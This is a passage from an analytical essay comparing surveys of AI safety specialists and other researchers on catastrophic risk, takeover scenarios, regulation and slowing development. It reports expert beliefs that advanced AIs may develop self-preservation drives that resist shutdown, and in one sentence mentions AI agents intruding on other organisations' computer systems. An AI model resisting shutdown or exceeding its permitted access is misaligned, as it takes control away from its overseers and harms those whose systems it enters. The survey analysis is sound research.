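The overall median of 10% is oddly low next to Bensinger's 30%. The question from Clarke and colleagues covered wars and deliberate misuse as well as AI that fails to do what its deployers intend, so it should have produced the higher figure. Bensinger and one of the other survey's organisers discussed several possible reasons:

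- MIRI supplied five of the 27 people who gave an affiliation in Bensinger's survey, and only one of 43 in the other.
- The 2020 survey had a menu of probabilities with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Bensinger let people write any number.
- Bensinger had recently argued in an online discussion that the risk was high, and some respondents may have been following it.
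- The 2020 survey went to more small organisations, including some that did not focus mainly on advanced AI.

Nobody has worked out how much each of these contributed. Two surveys of overlapping groups, less than a year apart, produced medians that differed by a factor of three. That is a large difference within one field, given that the headline gap between specialists and conference authors is a factor of five. The means were closer, at 23% and about 40%.

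### Which catastrophes specialists have in mind

Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the probability of five scenarios:

- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this scenario famous in his book *Superintelligence*.
- Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and humans lose all control once those systems are capable enough.
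- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of what people really care about, and humans permanently lose some influence over the future.
- Developments in AI lead to a catastrophic war between humans.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI, outside a war of that kind.

The medians for these scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The medians were close because respondents favoured different scenarios, not because the typical specialist considered them equally likely. Almost two-thirds of respondents (64%) gave 10% or less to at least three of the options, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

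Clarke and colleagues note that if respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option, the average distance between an individual's answer and the mean would have been about 28 percentage points. The actual distances were between 9 and 18 points, so specialists disagreed a lot but were well short of forming rival camps. Most were also unsure of their own answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

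The first three scenarios all involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave them a combined 50%. Specialists therefore attributed much of the danger to what people might do with AI, or to scenarios not on the list. Astral Codex Ten says the survey shows that most people in the field give unaligned AI about a 10% chance of causing human extinction. This overstates the result, because the 10% also included wars, misuse and futures in which humanity survives but falls permanently short of its potential.

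Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had also lowered their probability for the most famous scenario, a single dominant AI. Clarke and colleagues caution that these respondents may just have come to expect another disaster first. Respondents also tended slightly to worry about their own area. People in government and policy work gave somewhat more weight to war and misuse, and technical researchers gave more to AI systems with the wrong goals. Astral Codex Ten puts the difference at roughly 10% versus 15%.

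A more recent poll shows how easily the choice of specialists can determine which risk ranks first. *what is the alignment community thinking* (2026) reports the views of 14 researchers polled by CaML, an organisation that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. CaML then polled visitors to an online forum for effective altruists. On a scale from −5 to +5, the researchers leaned towards agreeing (+1.2) that, at the margin, work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) is more important than work on existential risks, while the forum's visitors leaned towards disagreeing (−1.2). A commenter pointed out that about half of the researchers worked mainly on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering, a far larger share than in alignment research generally, and CaML accepted the criticism.

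### Whether misaligned AI needs more resources

The summit survey asked whether people working on existential risks should direct more or fewer resources to each type of risk, not which catastrophe was most likely. Answers ranged from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Attendees most wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to take over, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. This risk averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents chose "more" or "much more". Misaligned AI takeover, the danger most closely associated with the field, averaged −0.14.

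Specialists may still worry about misaligned AI despite the negative score. The critic of the guest list thought the question was confusing. Some respondents may have wanted the whole field to grow and answered "more" to almost everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, so that more money for one risk meant less for another. One respondent said that every issue on the list deserved much more support, and that their answers mainly reflected which ones were most neglected. Someone answering this way could consider misaligned AI the greatest danger and still give it a low score because it already receives the most attention.

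The average also obscures a split by timeline. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into the problem of misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. The later group may see the problem as less urgent, or may think existing research has more time to solve it, but the survey included no question about reasons.

Attendees also chose up to three sub-fields as most in need of significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen, behind advocacy, policy and governance, efforts to influence companies, and relations between China and the United States. The doubts about marginal spending also apply here, since a well-funded sub-field can be vital without needing a large increase. One respondent wanted a separate category for slowing or pausing AI development and would have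 given it "much more".

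## Attitude surveys on regulation, slowing down and safety practices

When the summit attendees said where resources should go, they were judging what people ought to do, and such judgements depend on more than how dangerous someone thinks AI is. In the simplest terms, it makes sense to support a restriction on AI when

$$\Delta p \times L > C$$

where $\Delta p$ is the amount by which the restriction would lower the probability of a catastrophe, $L$ is how bad the catastrophe would be, and $C$ is what the restriction would cost, for example in medical advances that arrive later. People's values affect $L$ and $C$. Their trust in institutions affects $\Delta p$, because a rule only reduces risk if somebody writes and enforces it competently.

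A gap between specialists and other researchers on policy needn't reflect a gap on risk, and the two groups can also agree on policy while differing widely on risk. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. One expects an international agreement to halve it, a reduction of five percentage points. The other expects governments to bungle the agreement and puts the reduction at half a point, so their estimates of the policy's benefit differ tenfold. A third researcher might put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and still want strict rules because of surveillance or lost jobs.

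Answers to policy questions also become outdated quickly, because the questions usually use the present as their baseline. Someone who wanted more safety research in 2019 and has since seen the field grow could now answer "about the same" without having changed their mind.

### Safety research and publication in 2019

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) asked conference authors many such questions in September and October 2019, three years before ChatGPT. They wrote to 3,030 people, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Some had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and others had published there in 2015 and taken part in ESPAI's 2016 round. Respondents had somewhat weaker publication records than non-respondents and were more likely to work in universities.

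In 2019, 68% of respondents said that AI safety should have higher priority than it did at the time, compared with 49% in 2016. The two figures are not directly comparable because the definition of safety research changed. The 2016 survey defined it as work aimed mainly at minimising risks, beyond what improvements in capability would achieve anyway, and its examples included research on long-term existential risks. The 2019 definition covered work on making systems robust and trustworthy, and on getting them to do what their operators intend.

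Nearly every engineer wants a more robust system, so a researcher who thought talk of extinction was silly could easily have wanted more work on robustness and answered "more" in 2019 but not in 2016. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions may have caused the difference. The 68% is good evidence that conference authors valued safety in a broad sense, but not that they shared the specialists' particular worries.

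Another of their questions comes closer to those worries. Respondents rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage various issues carefully over the next ten years, from 0 ("not at all important") to 3 ("very important"). One was value alignment, which the questionnaire defined as AI systems being safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. Conference authors rated it significantly lower than the American public had in a 2018 survey, although still above "somewhat important". They rated failures of critical AI systems, biased criminal justice software and the safety of self-driving vehicles slightly higher than the public had. In 2019 those were mostly problems with systems that already existed or were under development.

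In the same survey, 59% of respondents agreed that research institutions should seriously discuss the ethical implications of a piece of work before publishing it, though only 20% agreed strongly. Researchers were debating this issue at the time. OpenAI had first released only a smaller version of its language model GPT-2 and withheld the full model for eight months, citing the danger of malicious use. In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to describe the wider impacts of their work, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds.

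Support for review was higher among people who were more familiar with safety research and among those who wanted it to have higher priority. The expertise explanation predicts this pattern, but so does self-selection, since people who worry about the consequences of research have more reason to read about safety. The 15% who chose the top of the familiarity scale, "very familiar (worked on the topic)", were not necessarily specialists. The definition was so broad that this group probably included many people who had worked on robustness for ordinary engineering reasons.

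Researchers wanted both review and openness. When Zhang and colleagues asked which parts of a project researchers must always share, 84% chose a high-level description of the methods and only 22% chose the trained model. Most thought researchers should be encouraged, but not required, to share the model. Answers did not differ significantly between university and industry researchers, even though companies have more to lose by giving their models away.

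### Whom researchers trust

Trust may explain some disagreements about regulation that risk estimates cannot. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how much they would trust various organisations to act in the public's interest if those organisations could strongly shape the development of advanced AI. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research bodies such as CERN, the European physics laboratory, scored highest, averaging above 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Respondents trusted national governments comparatively little, and the armed forces of the countries where they worked even less.

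These ratings suggest that concern about AI may be hard to turn into support for regulation. The bodies that researchers trusted most have little power to compel anyone, while national governments, which can pass and enforce laws, scored poorly. A conference author could therefore have wanted much stricter control of AI and still opposed a particular bill.

The American public gave the UN 1.06, far below the researchers' score, and gave the US military 1.56, whereas conference authors working in the United States gave that military 0.73. The wording of the two surveys differed somewhat, since the public rated its confidence in each body to develop or manage AI, but the contrast is too large for wording alone to explain. It also has little to do with how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

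Conference authors were quite willing to accept limits on AI work they objected to. In the same survey, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for military logistics. If their own organisation decided to work on such weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to. Saying so in a questionnaire didn't commit them to doing it, but the year before the survey, more than 3,000 Google employees had signed a petition against Project Maven, a computer vision project for the US Department of Defense, and the company then chose not to renew the contract. Of the conference authors, 59% supported Google's decision and 9% opposed it.

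Many general researchers in this sample held firm views about what AI researchers should refuse to build, contrary to the stereotype that they want no interference. Those views concerned weapons that people would deliberately use, and someone can oppose such weapons without having an opinion on whether AI might escape human control.

### How fast AI should progress

In October 2023, ESPAI surveyed a much larger group of conference authors. Grace and colleagues report that respondents still broadly agreed that research aimed at reducing AI's risks should have more priority. But fewer than a third thought that one safety problem, AI pursuing the wrong goals, was more valuable to work on now than other problems in the field. It is easier to support more safety research in general than to rank it above other work, because ranking requires deciding what should get less.

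Researchers were more divided about speed. In ESPAI, 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic, but some of them may have thought that a slowdown could not be achieved, or only through laws they disliked.

In the University College London survey of June and July 2024, which covered a broader group than ESPAI, respondents said whether they agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed, so roughly three in ten took neither side.

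The four in ten do not necessarily support a slowdown, because "as quickly as possible" is an extreme standard that someone content with the pace of 2024 could reject. The 29% may be more informative. Even with no mention of extinction or any other downside, fewer than a third of these researchers endorsed going as fast as possible, the position that critics often attribute to the field.

O'Donovan and colleagues also found that researchers who considered AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Among safety specialists, by contrast, belief in powerful AI tends to go with caution. But only about 5% of these researchers worried most about existential risk or alignment, so the rest could include many enthusiasts. Some may think AGI will be enormously beneficial, and others may see no point in delaying something they regard as certain to happen.

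In the London data, the people who already expected AGI were the keenest on speed. Shorter timelines alone may therefore do little to move general researchers towards the specialists' policies. This weakens the common assumption that conference authors are less cautious because they doubt that very capable AI is coming, and that a few more impressive systems would change their minds.

Researchers in the London survey gave 3,718 answers to an open question about what worried them most. Only 1.6% (about 60) concerned the speed of development, and another 1.0% concerned the opposite danger, that progress might stall or pause.

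Results on speed are very sensitive to wording and timing, among the public as well as researchers. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls from 2026, each with a different question. The share of American adults who said that AI was moving too fast, or should slow down, ranged from 55% to 77%. Since polls of one country in one year differed by as much as 22 percentage points, the gap of about five points between ESPAI's 35% and London's four in ten is not worth interpreting.

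### Regulation and responsibility

Respondents to the London survey were much more united on responsibility for AI's effects. Two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world impacts. O'Donovan and colleagues had not expected this, because developers of new technologies have often blamed harmful effects on users. But "held responsible" could mean anything from moral blame to unlimited legal liability, and a researcher might agree while thinking of executives at large companies rather than themselves.

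Nearly a quarter of the answers about worries, however, mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, all of which happen after developers have released a system. O'Donovan and colleagues see in this some evidence of a "division of moral labour", with scientists responsible for research and society for how it uses the results. The London team's full report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), adds that researchers and the public disagree about who should be responsible for using AI safely, and that researchers would rather involve the public after a technology exists than while deciding what to develop.

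Researchers favoured fairly strict rules on training data. Only one in four thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. More than 65% wanted companies either to get permission or to give creators a way to opt out. Among academics, 47% chose the strictest option, which required explicit permission from the original creator, as did 43% of people in industry. Only 37% of the British public chose it, but a quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers.

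Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers, even though the rule would be expensive for companies that employ industry researchers. Financial interest therefore does not seem to have determined people's answers here. It may have had more influence elsewhere, since researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. That difference could equally be due to self-selection, because people who think the risks are exaggerated may find it easier to take a job at an AI company.

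Nearly all the London respondents agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups of people. This is weak evidence of how much regulation they wanted, because hardly anyone would say that regulators should ignore a group, and supporters of light and heavy regulation can both agree. Separately, 4.0% named regulation as their greatest worry, but the category combined fears of too little, too much and bad regulation, so it doesn't show whether they wanted more or less.

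Two other surveys that O'Donovan and colleagues describe also suggest that AI researchers accept some restraint. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 people it classed as AI experts, who were more optimistic about AI than the public but also wanted more regulation, as the public did. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly. The wording partly explains the second result, because "acceptable" makes the cautious option hard to reject. The result still shows that most of those members did not think AGI was worth pursuing regardless of the risk.

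None of these answers shows how strict respondents think the rules should be, or whether they think the rules should cover the development of powerful models as well as their use. Safety specialists who work on governance spend much of their time on those questions. Someone who supports payment for artists but opposes every limit on training larger models would count as favouring regulation in most of the surveys above.

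### Signed statements

Open letters and signed statements are weaker evidence than surveys because nobody counts the people who decline to sign. For example, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, but the published list doesn't show how many people saw and considered it. The signatories would be 59% of that group if it numbered 2,000, but only 12% if it numbered 10,000.

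The signatories argue that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to back international work on technology and institutions for controlling the speed of automated AI development.

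That is a request for the means to slow down, and it does not commit anyone to using them. A person could sign because they want an immediate pause, want one available in an emergency, or think such tools will take years to build and may as well be started now. Some signatories added comments, and their views varied. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to begin designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

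Schulman also signed because he thought the statement would help to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, meaning that people would know that others knew it too. This is a sensible reason to sign a statement, but no survey respondent would have it. People sign statements to change what others think, and organisers choose the wording to attract signatures, so a statement doesn't measure opinion as a survey does. Anyone who agreed with only half of the text had to sign all of it or stay off the list.

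Who else has signed can also affect how easy it is to sign. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has signed, as have the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. An employee whose boss has signed risks little by following and may even feel some pressure to do so. Their signature is therefore weaker evidence of conviction than it would be at a company whose leaders were hostile.

The list includes people from both groups. Some work mainly on safety, such as Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google, and Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk. Others work mainly on making models more capable. The list shows that concern about losing control of AI is not confined to safety teams or to people outside the industry. Supporting this modest claim takes only a reasonable number of sincere people, and 1,171 is more than enough.

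The statement calls on the US government to support an international effort. Zhang and colleagues' respondents gave that government low trust ratings in 2019, but they trusted international bodies much more. Later in 2026, after AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' computer systems, Amodei and other industry leaders called for a more moderate pace of development. The Trump administration rejected the idea, according to Hendrix. Researchers who had doubted that the government would restrain AI development could take this as confirmation, whatever they thought of the risk.

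### Where the groups agree and where they part

Direct comparison is difficult because the surveys of specialists have mostly been about different things. The February 2026 summit survey concerned where people working on existential risk should put their resources, and only some of its items resemble anything that general researchers have answered:

| Subject | General researchers | Leaders at the 2026 summit |
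|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 68% wanted it to have higher priority (2019) | 15% put technical safety research among the sub-fields most in need of significantly more resources |
| Relations between the US and China | Lowest-rated of 13 issues, at 1.8 out of 3 (2019) | Ranked above technical safety research |
| Speed of progress | 35% would be most optimistic if it were slower (2023) | No item, though one respondent asked for one |
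| Review before publication | 59% in favour (2019) | No item |
| Rules on training data | More than 65% wanted some constraint (2024) | No item |

In the first row, general researchers seem keener on safety research than the safety field's own leaders, mostly because the two groups had different baselines. Conference authors were comparing safety with AI research as a whole, where it was a small speciality, while the summit's attendees were dividing resources within a movement that already spends heavily on technical safety. The same person could consistently want AI companies to move half their researchers to safety and the next charitable donation to go to policy work.

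The second row may reflect a real difference over how to reduce risk. Conference authors rated the risks from competition between the US and China well below every other issue on the list, whereas the American public gave them 2.52. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers may have thought the risks real but doubted that careful management by companies and governments would reduce them. Ratings also varied by where respondents took their first degree, averaging 2.26 for China and 1.59 for Europe. Many safety specialists, by contrast, consider the rivalry central, because a slowdown may fail if either country refuses to join. Timing could also explain much of the difference, since the surveys were more than six years apart and AI became a major subject of diplomacy in between.

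The two groups seem closer on the general direction of policy than their risk estimates would suggest. Majorities of general researchers have wanted more safety research, ethical review before publication and developers to be held accountable for what they build. Few specialists would probably object to any of these. The measures place little burden on most researchers and are useful against ordinary harms, so people can support them whether they put the chance of extinction at 0.1% or 50%.

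Slowing down is different because it would hold back the whole field, and its main benefit depends on how likely a catastrophe is. One would therefore expect higher risk estimates to make the most difference here, and general researchers were divided on the issue in 2023 and 2024. The disagreement does not seem to be mainly about whether AI could accelerate its own development. When ESPAI respondents read an argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct. Many conference authors thus took seriously the possibility behind the July 2026 statement, but only about a third said they would be happiest with slower progress.

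The groups may also disagree about open models. Most of the London respondents wanted advanced AI models to be open source, and most thought industry had too much influence over the direction of research. Open release makes sense to someone whose main fear is that a few companies will control the technology. But it would make the pace of development much harder to control, because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or stop them from improving it.

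## Studies that put the same questions to different kinds of expert

Specialists and general researchers have seldom answered the same questions, whether about policy, risk or timelines. A few studies have put one questionnaire to several kinds of expert, however, and these are better evidence than a pair of separate surveys. The difference $D$ between the average answers of safety specialists ($S$) and other researchers ($R$) has three parts:

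$$D = (\mu_S - \mu_R) + (w_S - w_R) + (b_S - b_R)$$

Here $\mu$ is what a group believes on average, $w$ is the effect of the survey's wording and date, and $b$ is the error that comes from who agreed to answer. With a shared questionnaire the two $w$ terms are nearly equal, so they mostly cancel, though perhaps not fully, since "AGI" and similar terms can mean different things to people in different fields. The $b$ terms may not cancel even roughly, for example if a surveyor reaches specialists through friends and everyone else by cold email.

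Even a perfect survey would reveal only the difference between the average views of safety specialists and general machine learning researchers. It could not show whether the specialists became worried by studying AI risk or chose to study it because they were already worried.

### Safety researchers, academics and industry staff

Field's 2025 survey is the most direct comparison of safety researchers with other machine learning researchers. Field emailed it to 1,090 people, each with a peer-reviewed paper or at least a year of postgraduate work in machine learning, and about 10% responded. The list included NeurIPS authors, around 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers from the ERA:AI Fellowship. Field ran the study as a fellow there and the fellowship paid for it, so the safety researchers probably had a more personal reason to reply than the NeurIPS authors.

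Respondents rated nine statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Field took the statements from objections that AI experts raised in 42 earlier interviews.

| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff | All who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 43% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 35% |
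| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 42% |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 27% |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have welfare that matters | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 | 57% |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 77% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 37% |
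| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 51% |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 17% |

The averages in the safety researchers' column probably come from seven people, because each one multiplied by seven gives a whole number, within rounding. By the same test, there were 14 industry staff. In a group of seven, one person changing an answer from 1 to 5 moves the average by more than half a point.

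The biggest gaps are still too wide to be due to chance. Safety researchers and academics differ by 1.7 points on whether people overstate catastrophic risks, while chance typically shifts an average of seven answers by only about 0.45 points. The two groups differ by nearly as much on whether people could always turn off a misbehaving AI.

The two groups differed by only about a third of a point on self-preservation. Both leaned towards thinking that advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves, but the academics were far less sure that this would stop anyone from switching them off. If that pattern holds in a larger sample, the disagreement is less about what goals AI systems will develop than about how well people could control them and how soon the problem will arise.

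Industry staff were the most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, yet they disagreed more strongly than the safety researchers with the idea that safety work wastes time. They may have been thinking of ordinary product safety. Fourteen people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Field also asked when AGI should be built, with four options ranging from "never" to "as fast as possible". Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". Industry staff were more divided, and about 36% (probably five people) preferred rapid development. Field found little consensus within any of the groups. People's preferences were related to their technical beliefs. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the statement about turning AIs off, compared with 1.8 for those who never wanted it built.

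In the survey, 78% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77% in the paper's table). Field treats this as common ground between the groups, but 43% also agreed that such risks are overstated. Since the two figures add up to more than 100%, at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because an engineer can think that newspapers exaggerate the danger of a dam failing and still expect dam engineers to worry about it. The 78% figure is therefore weak evidence of how likely respondents think a catastrophe is.

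### Whether knowing the arguments goes with concern

Field's case for the expertise explanation rests on how few respondents knew the safety literature. According to the abstract, only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but this misdescribes the result. The body of the paper reports that 21% knew the concept well or knew a fair amount about it, and that roughly another 16% knew a little.

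People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Although 63% of respondents were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed with one of its main predictions, that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs. Some respondents also lacked vocabulary from their own field, as 43% had never heard of empirical risk minimisation or knew only its name. This principle, choosing the model that makes the fewest errors on the training data, is standard textbook material.

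The few safety researchers in the sample could account for almost all of the link between familiarity and concern. Even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else, including them would create a correlation of about

$$r \approx \frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta_x\,\Delta_y}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y}$$

where $p$ is their share of the sample, $\Delta_x$ and $\Delta_y$ are how far they differ from everyone else in familiarity and in calling the risks overstated, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the spreads of those answers across the whole sample. Field's figures give $p \approx 0.08$, $\Delta_y \approx -1.7$ and $\sigma_y = 1.19$. Suppose the safety researchers averaged 3.5 on the familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4. The published percentages then imply a $\Delta_x$ of about 2.4 and a $\sigma_x$ of about 1.3, and $r$ comes out at about −0.19. The correlation that Field reports is −0.23.

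Another of Field's comparisons holds up somewhat better. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because a single 4 would have raised their average above 1.29. Removing all seven from the familiar group would raise its figure from 15% to a little over 20%, still about half the figure for the rest. But that would leave fewer than twenty people in the group, and a difference of this size between such small groups could easily be due to chance.

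These data are therefore compatible with the expertise explanation but give it little support. A better test would compare only conference authors, to see whether those who know the safety literature are more worried than those who don't. Even if they were, it might be because researchers who were already worried sought out that literature.

Field's questionnaire also contained a small experiment, which avoids that problem because chance decided who read what. Each respondent read one of four short passages:

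- an essay by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, on why AI systems might pursue the wrong goals
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning that is mostly about other technologies
- part of *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner tells a dramatic story about the near future
- a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the baseline.

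Respondents then rated the nine statements again. They became slightly more concerned overall, but Field could not show that any passage had an effect. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing.

The experiment could only have detected a large effect. Eighty-seven people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. With groups that small, the final answers of two groups would have to differ by around 0.7 points to rule out chance, though comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive. Five minutes with an essay evidently did not close the 1.7-point gap between academics and safety researchers. But the experiment could have missed a shift of a quarter of a point, which would matter a good deal across a whole field.

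Some readers explained what they found implausible. Several objected to extrapolation, and one compared it to assuming that Moore's law, the long-running trend towards smaller and cheaper transistors, would eventually produce human-level intelligence. Another complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". These readers seem to have understood the argument and thought it was a bad one, which is some evidence against Field's suggestion that scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. However, the comments are a selection, and the objections may apply mainly to the more dramatic passages.

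### Frontier labs and universities

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in 2025 and found a different divide, between researchers at frontier labs and those at universities. They had invited 182 people. Of the 25 interviewed, seven had written papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement (AI that makes better AI), eight had taken part in relevant conference workshops, and ten came through recommendations and contacts, including contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Seven worked at frontier labs at the time, four had left one, nine were academics, and five worked at other companies or nonprofits.

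The interviewees had thought far more about AI that does AI research than most conference authors have, so it is not very surprising that 20 of the 25 (80%) named it among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That figure therefore cannot be compared with the 3.4% of London respondents who brought up existential risk unprompted.

Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to remove. One PhD student thought language models could handle simple ideas but not the kind that changes a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas those are. Sixteen interviewees mentioned technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, such as limited computing power, though only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

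The two sides agreed more about risk than about growth. All but five interviewees named automated AI research as a top risk, so at least four of the nine academics did. Many of their reasons would apply even without explosive growth. In 17 interviews, people worried that AI would develop faster than institutions could adapt, and in six, that whoever automated research first would gain too much power.

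Interviewees' explanations for the divide resemble those given for the gap between safety specialists and everyone else. Lab researchers stressed that they had themselves watched confident predictions about what AI could not do fail every couple of years, and that they regularly discussed recursive improvement at work, with their managers' encouragement. Some also said that "deep believers" often leave universities for the labs. The more sceptical interviewees said that a company that depends on investors has reasons to exaggerate what its systems will soon do.

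Academics may also hold back their views. One interviewee said that raising an intelligence explosion at a university meant risking being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another thought it could endanger funding. If taking these scenarios seriously is embarrassing in a department and dismissing them is embarrassing at a lab, the two groups will sound further apart in conversation than they are in private. Anonymous questionnaires and interviews should reduce this difference, but they don't remove the effect of hearing only one side from colleagues for years.

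Field and colleagues recorded whether someone worked at a lab, but not whether they worked on safety there, so we cannot tell from the interviews how much safety researchers contributed to the labs' side of the divide. The labs also do not represent industry as a whole. Field's industry staff were the most likely of the three groups to call catastrophic risks overstated. In a Pew Research Center survey of AI experts, 63% of those at private companies expected AI's effect on the United States to be positive, compared with 55% of those at universities. Someone at a lab can expect both explosive growth and a good outcome.

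### A panel drawn from four professions

LEAP has a much larger sample than either of these studies, and it asks more precise questions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe the 339 experts who completed at least one of its first three surveys:

| Group | Experts | Examples of who belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | Highly cited AI researchers, authors of top-rated papers at NeurIPS or ICLR |
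| Industry | 76 | Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia and other AI companies |
| Economists | 68 | Professors, including some who study the effects of technology |
| Policy | 119 | Staff of think tanks such as Brookings, RAND and GovAI |

Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Each question comes with rules for judging the outcome, and the panel pays prizes for accuracy, so panellists have more reason to think about their answers than someone who responds to an unexpected email. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey.

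The four professions gave similar forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of professions on questions such as how much American electricity AI will use, or what share of working hours it will assist. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The comparisons are not independent, because the same people answered every question and one unusual group affects three of the six pairings, so 32 is less suspicious than it would otherwise be. Murphy and colleagues conclude that there are no systematic differences between the professions.

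Small groups can conceal real differences, as the researchers acknowledge. But experts and superforecasters on the same panel differed significantly on 30% of forecasts, usually because the superforecasters expected less progress. Comparing two professions with 76 people each is only slightly less sensitive than comparing 339 experts with 60 superforecasters, so the panel should have revealed a disagreement between the professions if it were as large as the one between experts and superforecasters.

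Individual experts still disagreed a great deal. In 2025 they were asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. A quarter gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Their profession didn't predict which group they fell into. Like ESPAI's results on seniority, this suggests that technical knowledge of AI does not push people's forecasts strongly in either direction.

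LEAP has no separate group for safety specialists, who are spread across its four professional groups. The policy group, for example, combines the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks, with the Abundance Institute and AI Now, which have quite different concerns. The closest substitute is a tag for panellists connected with effective altruism. Murphy and colleagues deliberately made the tag broad, applying it to anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk, but also to anyone who publicly supports effective altruism, identifies with it, or has an employer that ever had funding ties to it. The tag is a poor guide to what safety specialists think because it would include, for instance, an economist whose institute once received such funding.

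The tag is more useful for studying who responds. Tagged people were 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered, so they were roughly 2.4 times as likely as the others to take part. This is good evidence that people close to the safety community are more eager to answer surveys about AI, even when the surveys pay everyone and mostly cover topics such as electricity.

Murphy and colleagues used the tag to weight the answers, cutting the tagged group's share to 12%, and the results barely changed. If every tagged panellist had been on the same side of the median, the reweighting would have moved it by about a third of a standard deviation. The typical forecast did not move at all, and in each survey at least half moved by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. So on questions about adoption, investment and scientific progress, people with safety connections cannot have been uniformly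 at one extreme. The weighting also adjusted for age, employer and other characteristics, which could have hidden a small effect. The result may not hold for questions about extinction.

### Dates for AGI in 2026

LEAP's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, asked about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a demanding definition: a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

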